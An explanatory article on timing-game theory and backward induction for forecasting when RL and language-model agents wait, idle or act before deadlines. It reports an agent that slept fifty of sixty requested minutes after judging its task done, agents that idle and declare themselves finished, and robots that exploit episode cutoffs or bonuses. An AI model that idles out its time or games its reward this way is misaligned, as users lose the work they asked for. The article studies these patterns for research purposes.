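# Predicting when optimizing agents will delay: timing games, deadlines and observed behavior

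## What timing games are and which agents they are used to predict

In a timing game, each party chooses when to act, and its payoff depends on that choice and often on when the others act. Biologists have used such models to explain how long two animals keep up a standoff, and economists have used them to explain how long a losing firm stays in a market. The same models can help forecast whether AI agents with a deadline or a budget will act early, wait, or let the time run out.

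*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026), a benchmark of how well AI agents manage their running time, gives an example of this. A user asks an agent to keep improving a piece of work for one hour. The agent works for ten minutes, decides the task is complete, and sleeps for the other fifty. Some agents in the benchmark's records did much the same. To predict this, a forecaster would need to know what the agent gains by lasting the full hour, whether it can tell how much time has passed, and whether more work would improve the result. A timing model uses the gain to predict when the agent will act. The other two facts have to be measured. The models and many of the measurements have been published, but there is no established procedure for combining them into a forecast.

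### Stopping alone and stopping against others

Optimal stopping is the problem of choosing the best moment to act when an agent has no rivals to consider. Selling a house is the usual example. Offers arrive one at a time, and the seller must accept or refuse each on the spot and cannot return to a refused offer. In the lecture slides *Optimal Stopping*, the seller knows the odds of good and bad offers and the maximum number that will come. This limit affects every earlier decision, because a seller with nine offers still to come can be choosier than a seller with one.

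When an agent has rivals, deciding when to act becomes a timing game. *Caller Number Five and related timing games* (Park and Smith, 2008) sorts economists' models of these games into two classes. In a war of attrition, players lose by waiting, but each gains if the other gives in first. *Wars of Attrition* (Levin, 2004) gives the example of a department meeting that nobody may leave until enough people have volunteered for an exam committee. Everyone loses time by waiting, but each person hopes that somebody else will volunteer. In a pre-emption game, the prize grows as players wait, but each gains by moving before the other. The standard example is a pot of money that grows by one unit each period until a player takes it.

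Many situations combine both. Park and Smith's example is a radio station that gives concert tickets to the seventy-seventh caller. In their equilibrium, listeners call gradually at first and then all at once. The rush comes before the time when a lone call would have the best odds, because each listener tries to call just before the others. So a single set of payoffs can produce a long quiet period followed by a sudden rush, without anyone changing their mind.

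### Why an equilibrium may need random timing

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player could do better by changing only its own. Wars of attrition usually have several. In Levin's two-player version, one player can quit at once because the other would never quit, and the other has no reason to change its plan because its opponent quits at once, so there is no delay. The roles can also be swapped, so a forecaster cannot predict which player will quit from the definition of equilibrium alone.

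The equilibrium is different when the players are alike and nothing singles one of them out. Maynard Smith (1974) gives the argument in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*. Two animals display at each other over a prize worth *v*, and the contest costs both of them more the longer it lasts. Suppose every animal persists until the cost reaches exactly *m*. Luck then decides each contest, and the average payoff is *v*/2 − *m*. An animal that persists slightly longer wins every time and gets about *v* − *m*, so longer persistence spreads. But once *m* exceeds *v*/2, the average payoff is negative and an animal that leaves immediately does better by getting zero, so no fixed persistence time is stable.

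A random one is. Maynard Smith showed that the stable strategy draws its persistence *x*, measured as cost, from the density

p(x) = (1/v) e^(−x/v).

Against an opponent who draws from this distribution, every persistence time has an expected payoff of zero. If the prize is worth ten minutes of displaying, half the animals would give up within about seven minutes, 37% would be ready to go beyond ten, and 14% beyond twenty. The two contestants together display for ten minutes on average, so their combined effort equals the whole value of the prize.

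An animal doesn't have to choose its quitting time at random. Maynard Smith pointed out that a population of individuals with different fixed times, in the right proportions, would also be in equilibrium. Nalebuff and Riley (1985) discuss later work in which each contestant has private information, such as how hungry it is. Each then has a definite quitting time, but an observer who can't see hunger will still record varying times. They also found a continuum of asymmetric equilibria, in which contestants with a visible difference that doesn't affect the payoffs can persist for very different lengths of time. In either case, the forecast should be a distribution of times.

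### From duels to general models

The mathematical study of timing games began with duels, the subject of a 1949 RAND Corporation conference. In the typical problem, two shooters grow more accurate as they approach each other, which makes the duel a pre-emption game. Maynard Smith's paper started the literature on wars of attrition. He predicted from his model that contests would vary widely in length and that a contestant would give no sign of how much longer it would last. He compared both predictions with a 1968 study of Siamese fighting fish and found good agreement, since contest lengths varied and eventual winners and losers behaved alike until close to the end. This support is modest because variable contest lengths would also follow from many other models, and he admitted that his own did not explain the variety of behavior the fish displayed.

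Bishop and Cannings extended the model in 1978 to more general rewards and costs, and to contests of limited length, while keeping the two contestants alike. Economists soon applied it to price wars, bargaining and firms' exit from shrinking markets. Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson (1988), in *The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information*, let the two players differ and allowed any payoff if neither concedes before the end. This expiry payoff matters most for an agent with a deadline. They proved that equilibria without gradual random conceding always exist, and that random-timing equilibria are most likely when the horizon is infinite or the players are alike. So with a hard deadline and unlike players, the usual prediction is that either one side concedes at the start or both wait until time runs out, rather than conceding along Maynard Smith's exponential curve.

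Bulow and Klemperer's *The Generalized War of Attrition* later extended the model to *N* + *K* firms competing for *N* prizes. In the limit where firms pay nothing after dropping out, all but *N* + 1 firms drop out immediately, and the rest compete until one more leaves. *Mixed Markov-Perfect Equilibria in the Continuous-Time War of Attrition* (2024) treats contests whose payoffs depend on a changing state of the world, so a player may quit outright in some states and only at some probabilistic rate in others.

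### The agents and their limits

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent receives a description of its situation, picks an action and gets back a number, the reward. An episode is one run of the task from start to reset. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, write the quantity that the agent learns to maximize, its return, as

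G_t = R_(t+1) + γ R_(t+2) + γ² R_(t+3) + …

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. At γ = 0.99, putting off a reward of 1 by a hundred steps cuts its value to 0.37. At γ = 1, delay costs nothing in itself. In the language of timing games the discount factor is a price on waiting, and the designer sets it. (It shrinks later penalties too, which gives an agent that expects a penalty some reason to put it off.)

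A language-model agent is a language model inside a program, often called a harness, that carries out the model's commands and feeds the results back to it for the next turn. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) trained such agents by reinforcement learning. In their coding tasks, an episode ends when the agent issues a completion command or reaches a cap on turns, and the basic reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. They did not discount later rewards, so any pressure to finish early had to come from the budget and the penalties for exceeding it. An agent that learns from success alone in this set-up has no reason to hurry or to delay.

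A timing model can apply without the agent solving an equation, whether the agent is a fish or a language model. Maynard Smith argued that natural selection favors whatever persistence leaves more offspring, so reproductive success can serve as the payoff. Training on reward supplies a similar argument for AI agents. The argument is good for an agent trained on the task in question, but much weaker for a general-purpose model on a new task, because its training rewards came from other tasks.

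"Deadline" can also mean several things for these agents. Anthropic's *Getting started* page for its coding agent lists an option that caps the number of turns. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) caps tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes. It allows 2,500 for a box-pushing puzzle and counts any run over the cap as a failure. It distinguishes such internal budgets from external ones, which an agent's actions use up, and includes a simulated warehouse where the agent uses up dollars, weeks and storage space. The harness in *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) limits both clock time and model calls. It gives the agent a tool for reading each budget and stops the run when either runs out.

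How much of its budget an agent uses by waiting depends on whether the budget is measured in clock time, turns or tokens. One command to sleep for fifty minutes uses fifty minutes of clock time but only one turn and very few tokens. A long stretch of reasoning may use thousands of tokens and also count as one turn, so a cap on turns barely limits either. In *SentinelBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents monitor something over a long period, a special waiting command cost substantially less than an ordinary sleep command, but OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reacted about nine seconds later at the median when it used the special command.

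Whether the agent knows the limit also matters. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) describes a game in which two language-model agents choose each period to attack or do nothing, and the first attack ends the game. The code stops after ten periods, but nobody tells the agents this. A forecast that reasons back from period ten would therefore assume knowledge the agents don't have.

### Three reasons for delay

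An idle agent looks much the same from outside whatever the cause, and there are at least three causes to separate.

Waiting may be the best move. Pardo and colleagues built a small grid on which an agent had three steps to reach a goal, with a penalty of 1 for every move and none for standing still. A time-aware agent, whose input included the time remaining, learned to head for a goal when there was time to reach it and otherwise to stand still. Someone who watched without knowing the payoffs might mistake this correct play for a failure to learn.

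The agent may also misjudge time. A language model has no internal clock and can only infer the time from its context. In one of Ofengenden and Andriushchenko's runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had 75 seconds to spend on a question but reasoned for ten minutes before it first checked the clock, and answered after fifteen. Models also misjudge budgets. Lin and colleagues asked five models, at successive points in a run, whether the task was still achievable. On runs that eventually failed, the models still answered yes more than 70% of the time when 60% of the budget was gone. An agent with beliefs like these will carry on long after a well-informed one would have quit, but not for strategic reasons.

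The remaining possibility is that the agent has nothing useful left to do. In the AgentTime experiments, asking agents to work for longer, typically sixteen times as long, left the score unchanged on nearly two thirds of tasks. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes coding agents that ran for tens of hours with no assigned goal. After a few hours, an agent became less active and often fell into idling loops. It frequently declared itself done, and an automatic message then urged it to continue. Restarting the session every hour helped, so session length probably also contributed to the idling.

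The causes can combine. The agent that slept for fifty minutes had, as far as it could tell, finished the work, and the user had asked for an hour, so sleeping was an easy way to comply literally with the request. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko caution that sleep is not evidence of an attempt to evade monitoring. One way to find the cause is to change one thing at a time, by increasing the reward for finishing early, showing the agent a clock, or adding worthwhile work. If only one of these changes stops the idling, that is decent evidence of the cause.

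### What counts as a successful forecast

A forecast has to give a time of action or, where the equilibrium is random, a probability that the agent will have acted by a given time, because a claim like "the agent may stall" is compatible with any behavior. Testing a probability takes many runs. In the ten-minute display contest above, an animal that is still there after twenty minutes doesn't refute the model, which predicts that 14% of animals are willing to stay that long.

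The forecast should also include the direction of the change in time when the limit changes. Payoffs are usually guesses, and a wrong guess is more likely to make the predicted minute wrong than the predicted direction. If the requested time becomes sixteen times as long, an agent that works until the task is done should run for the same time as before, while one that fills whatever time it gets should run sixteen times as long. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found that running time grew by a factor of 1.9 for Fable 5.1 and 12.1 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Neither rule is exact, and applying either one to both agents would have given a badly wrong forecast for one of them.

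How delay changes with the payoffs also matters in games between agents. *Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs* (2025) reports that language-model agents tended to end a war of attrition early. That fits the equilibrium in which one player quits at once, but it also fits agents that ignore the payoffs. The random-timing equilibrium gives a more specific prediction. If the prize doubles for both players and the cost of waiting stays the same, the average time that a player is prepared to hold out should double.

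## Working out when a single agent with a deadline should wait

An agent with a deadline and no rivals has an optimal stopping problem, and backward induction is the standard way to solve it. The calculation starts with the value of the agent's best choice at the last moment, when it can no longer wait. One step earlier, the agent should wait if that value is higher than what it would get by acting at once. The same comparison applies at each earlier step, back to the start.

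Let V_k be the most that the agent can expect when k steps remain, and A_k what it gets by acting at that point. Then

V_k = max{ A_k , −c + γ E[V_(k−1)] }

Here c is the penalty for waiting one step, γ is the discount factor, and E averages over what may happen during that step. V_0 is the expiry payoff. The agent should wait whenever the second term is larger than the first. If it has several actions, or if the task continues after it acts, each action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the situation it leads to, with one fewer step remaining.

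### The quantities to write down

The penalty for waiting can depend on where the agent waits. *About Time* (Roy, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) gives reinforcement-learning agents an explicit option to delay before each action. In one of its examples, an agent can pause for one step in either of two places, and its route and finishing time are the same either way. The penalty for waiting is 1 per step in one place and 4 in the other, so at a discount factor of 0.9 the returns are about 6.4 and 5.1, respectively. Predicting this agent's behavior therefore requires predicting where it will wait as well as how long.

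The reward for acting may also change with time. In another of their examples, a taxi earns more by pausing before each move, as if in heavy traffic, but loses the fare if it doesn't pick up its passenger by time 14.

An agent may also learn something by waiting. Suppose the house seller's offers are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and an unsold house is worth nothing. The last offer is worth 50 on average, so a seller with one more offer to come should refuse anything below 50. With two more to come the threshold is 62.5, and with nine it is 85. If waiting for each new offer costs 10, these thresholds fall to 40, 48 and 55. If every offer were certain to be 50, the seller would learn nothing by waiting and should take the first one.

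The discount factor and the expiry payoff are the last items on the list. Forecasters can easily overlook the expiry payoff because it is often zero, but under some rewards an agent does better by running out of time than by finishing.

The probabilities are often unknown, so the forecaster has to estimate them from samples. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the natural procedure, which is to build a model of the task from the samples and apply backward induction as if the model were true. The number of samples in its accuracy guarantee grows with the fourth power of the number of steps, so the guarantee requires sixteen times as many samples when the deadline doubles.

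### Two tasks where the agent should stand still

Pardo and colleagues designed several small tasks in which the right action depends on the time left. In the simplest, Last Moment, the agent starts in a state where it can stay for a reward of 0 or jump for a reward of 1. Jumping leads to a trap, where every later step gives a reward of −1.

With no discounting, jumping with k steps left is worth 1 − (k − 1). On the last step, jumping is worth 1 and staying is worth 0. With two steps left, jumping is worth 0, while waiting one step and then jumping is worth 1. Waiting is also better at every earlier step, so the best plan is to jump on the last step. In a 100-step episode, this agent does nothing for the first 99 steps, and a record that ended there would look like a complete failure to act.

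Discounting can reverse the answer. Jumping now rather than one step later brings the reward forward but adds one penalty on the next step, for a net gain of 1 − 2γ, where γ is the discount factor. The agent should therefore wait for the last step if γ is above one half and jump immediately if it is below, however long the episode is.

An agent that can't tell the time can't carry out the plan, because every step before the jump looks the same to it. Pardo and colleagues concluded that its best policy is never to jump. That is right for episodes of three or more steps, but in a two-step episode the agent does better by flipping a coin at each step to decide whether to jump, which earns 0.25 on average.

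The Two-Goal Gridworld, the three-step task described earlier, gives a reward of 50 for reaching one corner and 20 for reaching the opposite one. An agent three moves from the larger goal should head for it, because its total will be 47 after the penalty for moving. An agent four moves from the nearest goal should stay put.

The agent without a clock headed for the closest goal even when it had too little time to reach it. It didn't need a clock to play well, since an agent that follows the right policy from its starting cell can decide by position alone. The problem arose during training, because the learning algorithm kept a single value for each cell, whatever the time left. After each move that didn't end the episode, it updated that value using the estimated value of the next cell, even when too few steps remained to reach the goal from there. High values near the goals therefore raised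 the estimates for cells too far away to benefit. By the formula that Pardo and colleagues give for this effect, a cell four moves from the larger goal ends up with an estimated value of about 12, when its true value is 0. Backward induction would have predicted that the agent would stay idle when it couldn't reach a goal in time, but the trained agent kept moving.

### When to take a risk: Queue of Cars

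In Queue of Cars, an agent drives a car stuck behind a line of traffic, nine slots from an exit. At each step it can stay in line, which moves it forward one slot with probability 0.5, or overtake, which moves it forward one slot with probability 0.8 but causes a crash that ends the episode with probability 0.1. With either action, it otherwise stays in the same slot. The only reward is 1 for reaching the exit, and there is no discounting, so the value of a position is the probability of reaching the exit in time.

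Pardo and colleagues published these rules and a map of what their trained agents did, but not the values. Backward induction gives the following chances of success, assuming the agent makes the best choices from the next step on.

| Steps left | One slot away, safe move | One slot away, risky move | Two slots away, safe move | Two slots away, risky move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.800 | 0 | 0 |
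| 2 | 0.900 | 0.880 | 0.400 | 0.640 |
| 3 | 0.950 | 0.890 | 0.770 | 0.784 |
| 4 | 0.975 | 0.895 | 0.867 | 0.838 |

An agent one slot from the exit with two steps left can make the safe move or overtake. The safe move succeeds half the time. If it fails, the agent can still overtake on the last step, so its total chance of exiting is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.90. Overtaking at once succeeds with probability 0.8 and leaves the agent in place to try again with probability 0.1, so the total is 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.88. The agent should therefore overtake only when it has one step left.

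When the agent is two slots away, it should overtake with two or three steps left, but not with four. With one step left, neither move can succeed, so the model doesn't predict which one the agent will choose. An agent may act arbitrarily in such a position, and a forecaster shouldn't count that as an error.

Overtaking, the risky move, is better than waiting when an agent that stays in its slot for the next step would have less than three quarters of the chance of getting out that it would have had one slot further on. The whole pattern follows from this inequality. At the start, nine slots from the exit, the agent should overtake first if it has nine to twelve steps left and wait first if it has thirteen. It gets out in only 13% of episodes with nine steps, because it has to overtake every time, compared with 46% with thirteen.

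A low discount factor can have much the same effect as a short deadline. An agent that is one slot from the exit and has unlimited time should stay in line if its discount factor is above about 0.86. Below that, getting out sooner is worth the risk of crashing. A forecaster who sees an agent overtake early therefore can't tell from that alone whether it is short of time or discounts the future heavily.

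### What trained agents did

Pardo and colleagues trained agents on Queue of Cars with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm. The time-aware version, which received the remaining time as an extra input, learned to adjust its risks to both the time left and the distance to the exit, in line with backward induction. Standard PPO lacked this input and could only learn a fixed mixture of safe and risky moves for each position. It settled on different mixtures depending on the random seed, and none was optimal. A forecaster who applied the table to standard PPO would have wrongly predicted that it would respond to the deadline.

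The agent in *R2L* (2025), a newer method, makes the same adjustment on a road network, where it maximizes its probability of arriving within a time budget. At one junction, it takes a shorter but potentially riskier road when it has less than about 17 units of time left, and it can favor reliability when it has more.

Pardo and colleagues also compared the two versions of PPO on 19 simulated control benchmarks, most of them robots that have to move or balance. Knowing the remaining time made training more stable and improved performance on many tasks. At a discount factor of 0.99, standard PPO often did as well at first but then stopped improving. As the agents got better, they fell over less and reached the time limit more often, so situations that looked identical began to have very different returns. Without discounting, standard PPO often got drastically worse.

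The clearest deadline behavior came from Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that is rewarded for moving forward. In episodes of 300 steps, the time-aware agent hopped normally, then dived forward just before the end. The dive gained some distance, and the episode ended before the resulting fall could reduce the reward. Without the remaining time in its input, the PPO agent didn't learn to dive. When it was also trained with no discounting, it sometimes learned to actively stay in place and collect the bonus for remaining upright. This can't be a response to the deadline, even though it looks like stalling, because the agent had no information about the time left.

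Agents without a clock often do reasonably well. Pardo and colleagues suggest several reasons, including time limits so long that agents rarely reach them, strong discounting, and indirect clues to the time. For example, a robot that always runs at the same speed can infer the time from the distance it has covered. Before predicting that an agent will ignore its deadline, a forecaster should check for such clues as well as an explicit clock.

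### Limits that exist only during training

The Hopper's dive is the best move if the task ends after 300 steps, but a bad way to run if the robot is supposed to keep going. Pardo and colleagues therefore separate two kinds of time limit. When the limit is part of the task, the agent should see the remaining time and plan for it. When the limit exists only because researchers restart training runs to give the agent more varied experience, the agent should learn to act as if it could continue.

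The second kind needs a correction to the learning rule. Many algorithms estimate the value of a state from the reward for the next step plus the estimated value of the state it leads to, which is known as bootstrapping. When an episode really ends, there is nothing further to add. The common mistake was to treat a training cutoff in the same way, as if no more reward had been available. Partial-episode bootstrapping, the correction that Pardo and colleagues proposed, uses the target

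y = r if the task itself ends, and

y = r + γ v̂(s′) otherwise, including when time runs out,

where r is the reward and v̂(s′) is the estimated value of the next state. With this change, the gridworld agent always went for the larger goal, however far away it was. A Hopper trained on episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours.

So the same robot, trained with the same 300-step cutoff, may or may not dive at the end, depending on a line of training code. Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024) describe a similar case in their paper on *Gymnasium*, a standard software library for training environments. If a car race truly ends at the finish line, the best driver can be on course to crash just beyond it. If the finish is only a cutoff, a driver trained with the correction will slow down for a bend that it never reaches. Gymnasium now reports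 the two endings as separate signals, which its predecessor did not clearly do, and newer libraries such as *Jaxnasium* (2026) do the same. The signals only make the correction possible, so a forecaster also has to check whether the learning algorithm uses them.

It is less clear how much the correction matters. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) found significant improvements on simulated walking tasks, particularly on two where agents often reached the limit. Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020), in *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, trained more than 250,000 agents on five similar tasks and found no apparent effect, though changing the discount factor had a large one. They thought the limit of 1,000 steps was probably too long for the ending to matter. The arithmetic supports this, since at a discount factor of 0.99 a reward 300 steps away keeps only 5% of its value,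 and most of a 1,000-step episode is more than 300 steps from the end. But *Learning to Locomote* used the same default limit, so length can't fully explain the different results. The choice of algorithm may also matter, since Andrychowicz and colleagues studied methods that learn mainly from fresh experience, while Pardo and colleagues found serious damage in one that repeatedly reuses old experience.

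The correction is now ordinary practice in robotics. *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) applied it to robots that received no clock input and so could not have predicted a timeout. In *Bridging the Gap*, Sabatini, Li and Hutter (2026) adapted it to a method that stores and reuses experience, as one of several changes that brought the method's performance up to PPO's on seven different legged robots. A deadline model would be unsuitable for forecasting how these robots behave near the end of an episode, because their training was designed to make them ignore the time limit.

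### Caps on language-model agents

Developers of language models face the same choice when an answer or a run reaches its cap during training. They can penalize it, which makes the cap part of the task, or leave it out of the update, so that the model learns nothing from reaching the cap.

*DAPO* (2025), a training system for reasoning models, found that penalizing every cut-off answer added noise, because the model could lose reward for sound reasoning that was merely long. It first left those answers out, then proposed a graduated penalty for excessive length. *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026) leaves out research-agent runs that fail only because they exceed a limit on tokens or turns, but still uses their rewards when judging the other runs. Like partial-episode bootstrapping, this keeps the cutoff from counting directly against the model, but it is a weaker correction because it doesn't estimate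 the reward the model would have received by continuing.

How training treats cut-off answers affects how much a model writes. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) reports a comparison in which a model penalized for cut-off answers wrote more concisely than one whose cut-off answers were left out, and still scored better, particularly on coding. Without a visible budget, such penalties can teach a model to be brief in general, but not to be brief only when little budget remains.

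More recent training methods for agents often show the budget to the model. Lamb and colleagues include the initial and remaining budget in the text the agent reads, and they vary the initial budget between episodes so the agent can't memorize one limit. *AdaTurn* (2026) tells an image-inspecting agent its maximum number of turns at the start. The agent can use extra turns to check its work when the budget is large, and learns to answer from partial evidence when it is small. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) puts the number of remaining turns in the prompt. A run that exhausts them gets no success reward and, in PPO training, no estimated future value. Pardo and colleagues recommended this treatment for a limit that belongs to the task. Backward induction is a reasonable starting point for forecasting the behavior of an agent trained this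 way, but a much poorer one for a model that never saw its budget and whose cut-off runs were discarded.

### Why a clock alone doesn't prevent idling

Later work on robots found that telling an agent how much time remains does not guarantee that it will use that time well. In *Time as a Control Dimension in Robot Learning*, Jia and Chen (2025) trained robot arms to stack cubes, pour grains and open drawers on a schedule. One version received the remaining time as an input but no new reward for using it well. Its behavior hardly changed with the schedule, and it often sat idle before acting.

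They then added a penalty for finishing earlier or later than scheduled. The robot used its time somewhat better but still tended to idle and then rush. Backward induction probably explains why. If the penalty depends only on the finishing time, and nothing else in the reward penalizes rushing, a robot that waits and then moves quickly can score as well as one that works steadily.

So Jia and Chen added a limit on how violently the objects could move, and made it stricter when the robot had more time. The full version spent 62.2% more time moving the objects and still finished on schedule. With twice the minimum time, it stacked real cubes successfully in nine trials out of ten, while a robot trained without a clock succeeded in one. The clock let the robot adapt to the schedule, and the other two changes made adapting worthwhile.

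The same researchers later studied the opposite problem, robots that take too long. *Temporal Self-Imitation Learning* (Jia and Chen, 2026) describes robots that lingered near partly solved positions because they were rewarded there for partial progress. One common remedy is a small penalty for every step. In their comparison, the penalties over a full episode added up to a tenth of the reward for success, so a robot that could gain more than that by lingering still had a reason to linger. Their alternative gives a bonus that depends on the fastest success so far from the same starting position. A robot that matches the record receives twice the basic reward for success, and one that takes twice as long receives one and a half times the basic reward. In 15 simulated manipulation tasks, the complete method, which also replays the fastest successes during training, succeeded about 95% of the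 time, while step penalties and fixed time targets both did worse.

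## Adding rivals: when each agent waits for another to give in

A robot that stacks cubes on a schedule only has to predict its own task. An agent with a rival also has to predict when the rival will act, and the rival has to predict the same about the agent. Suppose two coding agents work in one repository and the same broken test blocks them both. Whichever agent fixes the test loses time on its own assignment, and the other benefits without doing the work. Each is better off if the other fixes it, but both lose time while they wait.

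### Three payoffs to compare

Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson, in *The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information*, describe a two-player timing game by what a player gets at each moment if it moves first, if the other moves first, and if both move together. A forecaster can write down these three payoffs for each agent. The situation is a war of attrition if an agent always does better when the other moves first than when it moves first itself or both move together, and if the payoff from moving first falls over time. The broken test fits this description because an agent that is going to make the repair should make it now, but would rather leave it to the other.

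In a pre-emption game, the payoff from moving first rises over time, and the agent that moves first does better than the other. Suppose two agents can claim a reward that starts at zero and grows by 1 a minute for twelve minutes, and the agent that doesn't claim it gets 4. A lone agent would wait the full twelve minutes. With a rival, neither agent wants to claim the reward in the first four minutes, because it is worth less than the 4 the other agent would get. After that the claimant does better, so each agent wants to move just before the other. This brings the claim forward to about minute 4, eight minutes earlier than a single-agent model would predict.

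Two other patterns are easier. If the payoff from moving first is rising but the payoff from moving second is even higher, both agents wait. If the payoff from moving first is falling and the payoff from moving second is lower, both act immediately. A situation can also change class partway through. Hendricks and his co-authors mention a model of technology adoption in which each firm at first gains by adopting before its rival and later gains by letting the rival go first.

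When agents act in rounds, as most language-model agents do, the equilibria are particularly sensitive to the payoff from moving together, because two agents can often move in the same round. In continuous time, they almost never move at the same instant.

### How fast agents give in

Let V be the prize, meaning what an agent gains if the other gives in and it doesn't have to, and let c be the cost of waiting per unit of time. Suppose the other agent gives in at rate λ. An agent that waits a short time dt longer pays c·dt and wins V with probability λ·dt. If the cost is larger than the expected gain, it should give in now, and if the gain is larger, it should wait. It is willing to randomize only if the two are equal, so

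λ = c/V.

Levin derives the rate this way and gets the same exponential distribution as in Maynard Smith's animal contests. If an agent gains 10 by avoiding the repair and loses 1 for each minute it waits, each agent gives in at a rate of 0.1 per minute. At that rate, an agent would hold out for ten minutes on average if its rival never gave in. The contest lasts only five minutes on average because it ends as soon as either agent gives in.

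Payoffs that don't change in a straight line need the more general formula from Hendricks and colleagues. If L(t) is an agent's payoff from moving first at time t and F(t) its payoff when the other does, the other agent must give in at the rate

λ(t) = −L′(t) / (F(t) − L(t)).

The numerator is how fast the agent's payoff from conceding falls, and the denominator is how much the agent gains if the rival concedes instead.

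An agent's concession rate therefore depends on its rival's payoffs. In Levin's example, waiting costs both players 1, but the prize is worth 5 to one and 10 to the other. The player with more to gain gives in twice as fast and loses two thirds of the contests. Levin finds this strange and suggests that an equilibrium in which the player with less to gain drops out immediately might be more realistic. So the formula is a reasonable starting point when agents are alike, but it is doubtful when they are visibly unequal.

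Adding agents lengthens the average delay. Levin gives the example of penguins waiting for one of them to jump into the water and show whether there are sharks. If any one of n agents can do the job and all the others benefit, an agent that waits can benefit when any of its n − 1 rivals gives in, so each gives in at the rate c/((n − 1)V). By this formula, two coding agents take five minutes on average to repair the test, and ten take nine minutes.

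### Adding a deadline

Now suppose a human repairs the test after twelve minutes if neither agent has done so, and this outcome is worth 4 to each agent. An agent that gives in at minute t loses t by waiting and gains nothing, so its payoff is −t. An agent that waits for the human gets 4 − 12 = −8. After minute 8, giving in is therefore worse than waiting for the human.

The deadline doesn't change the concession rate before minute 8, because the comparison that sets the rate involves only the next moment. Each agent gives in at a rate of 0.1 per minute until minute 8, and neither gives in after that. Each is still waiting at minute 8 with probability e^(−0.8), or about 45%, so both reach the deadline in about 20% of contests. As a check, an agent that plans to wait the full twelve minutes has an expected payoff of zero, the same as one that gives in at the start.

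Hendricks and colleagues prove that this pattern holds for matched players. Either player may concede until the payoff from moving first has fallen to the payoff from letting time run out, and then neither moves. Here the length of that quiet period is the expiry payoff divided by the cost of waiting. The table gives calculated results for the repair example with a twelve-minute deadline.

| Payoff to each agent if time runs out | Time after which nobody gives in | Deadline reached, two agents | Deadline reached, ten agents |
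|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Minute 8 | 20% | 41% |
| 2 | Minute 10 | 14% | 33% |
| 0 | Minute 12 | 9% | 26% |

If the deadline is shorter than four minutes, nobody ever gives in. With a three-minute deadline, an agent that waits gets at least 4 − 3 = 1, while giving in yields at most zero. This forecast is unusually safe because it requires no assumption about what the other agent will do.

Running out of time may also be worse than giving in at the last moment. Hendricks and colleagues give the example of a firm that loses an oil lease if it hasn't drilled by a certain date. They prove that gradual random conceding can't then be an equilibrium in continuous time, but it can be when players move in rounds. Suppose the two coding agents choose simultaneously once a minute. Each loses 1 in every round where nobody gives in, and a further 5 if they reach the deadline. When both randomize, each gives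 in with probability 9% in every round before the last, and 37.5% in the last. The penalty doesn't change the probability of giving in during the early rounds, but it produces a burst of concessions at the end, much like the deadline effect in negotiations. In 14% of the contests that reach the last round, both agents give in together.

### When waiting is profitable

Players in the models so far lose something by waiting, but in *A Reverse War of Attrition* (Stańczak and Struski, 2026) they earn money by waiting. The main example is two shops that still have old stock after the cost of replacing it has risen. Each shop profits by selling at the old price, and it can profit more once the other has raised its price and lost its customers. But the extra demand may empty its shelves, so the shop that raises its price second also pays a lump-sum penalty. Stańczak and Struski suggest that reserved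 AI computing capacity could play the same role as the stock.

In the only symmetric equilibrium, nobody moves for a while, and then moves are spread over the remaining time. In the simplest version, waiting earns a fixed amount per minute and moving second carries a penalty. If waiting earns 1 a minute, the penalty is 5, and the limit is twelve minutes, nobody moves before minute 7, and each player then moves at a random moment in the last five minutes. If earnings double once the rival has moved, nobody moves before about minute 8.5.

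This is nearly the reverse of the repair example, where concessions come early and the quiet period is at the end. A forecaster who assumes that waiting hurts the players when it benefits them could therefore predict activity at the wrong time. But the result holds only if both players commit to their dates in advance. Once a rival has moved, the remaining player has already incurred the penalty and may want to keep earning, so it may depart from the equilibrium if it can change its plan. Most language-model agents can reconsider at every turn, so this game better describes actions that agents schedule in advance.

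### When the agents have different payoffs

If the human's repair in the coding example is worth 4 to agent A and 2 to agent B, A will not give in after minute 8, but B would still rather give in than wait until minute 10. If both are still waiting at minute 9, B knows that A will hold out and gives in immediately. A can foresee this, so it has no reason to give in shortly before minute 8. B then has no reason to wait at that point either. The same reasoning applies at each earlier moment back to the start, so B should give in at once.

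Hendricks and colleagues establish the general version of this result for subgame-perfect equilibria, in which each player's plan must still make sense at every point the game might reach. Any difference in expiry payoffs is enough. If A gets 4 at expiry and B gets 3.99, the share of contests that reach the deadline falls from up to 20% to zero. Real agents are unlikely to know each other's payoffs that precisely, so a forecaster shouldn't rely on such a small difference. A large, visible difference is better evidence that B will give in early.

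### Private information

Often an agent knows how much the prize is worth to itself but not to its rival. Levin works out the quitting times for the symmetric equilibrium. A player's quitting time T(v) increases with its own value v for the prize. With a waiting cost of 1 per unit of time,

T′(v) = v·h(v),

where h(v) is the probability density of rivals with value v, divided by the share of rivals with a value of at least v. Suppose the values are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. A player with a value of 2 then quits after 14 seconds, one with a value of 5 after 1.9 minutes, and one with a value of 9 after 14 minutes. The last of these may spend more than the prize is worth to it, but the earlier minutes are already lost when it decides whether to continue.

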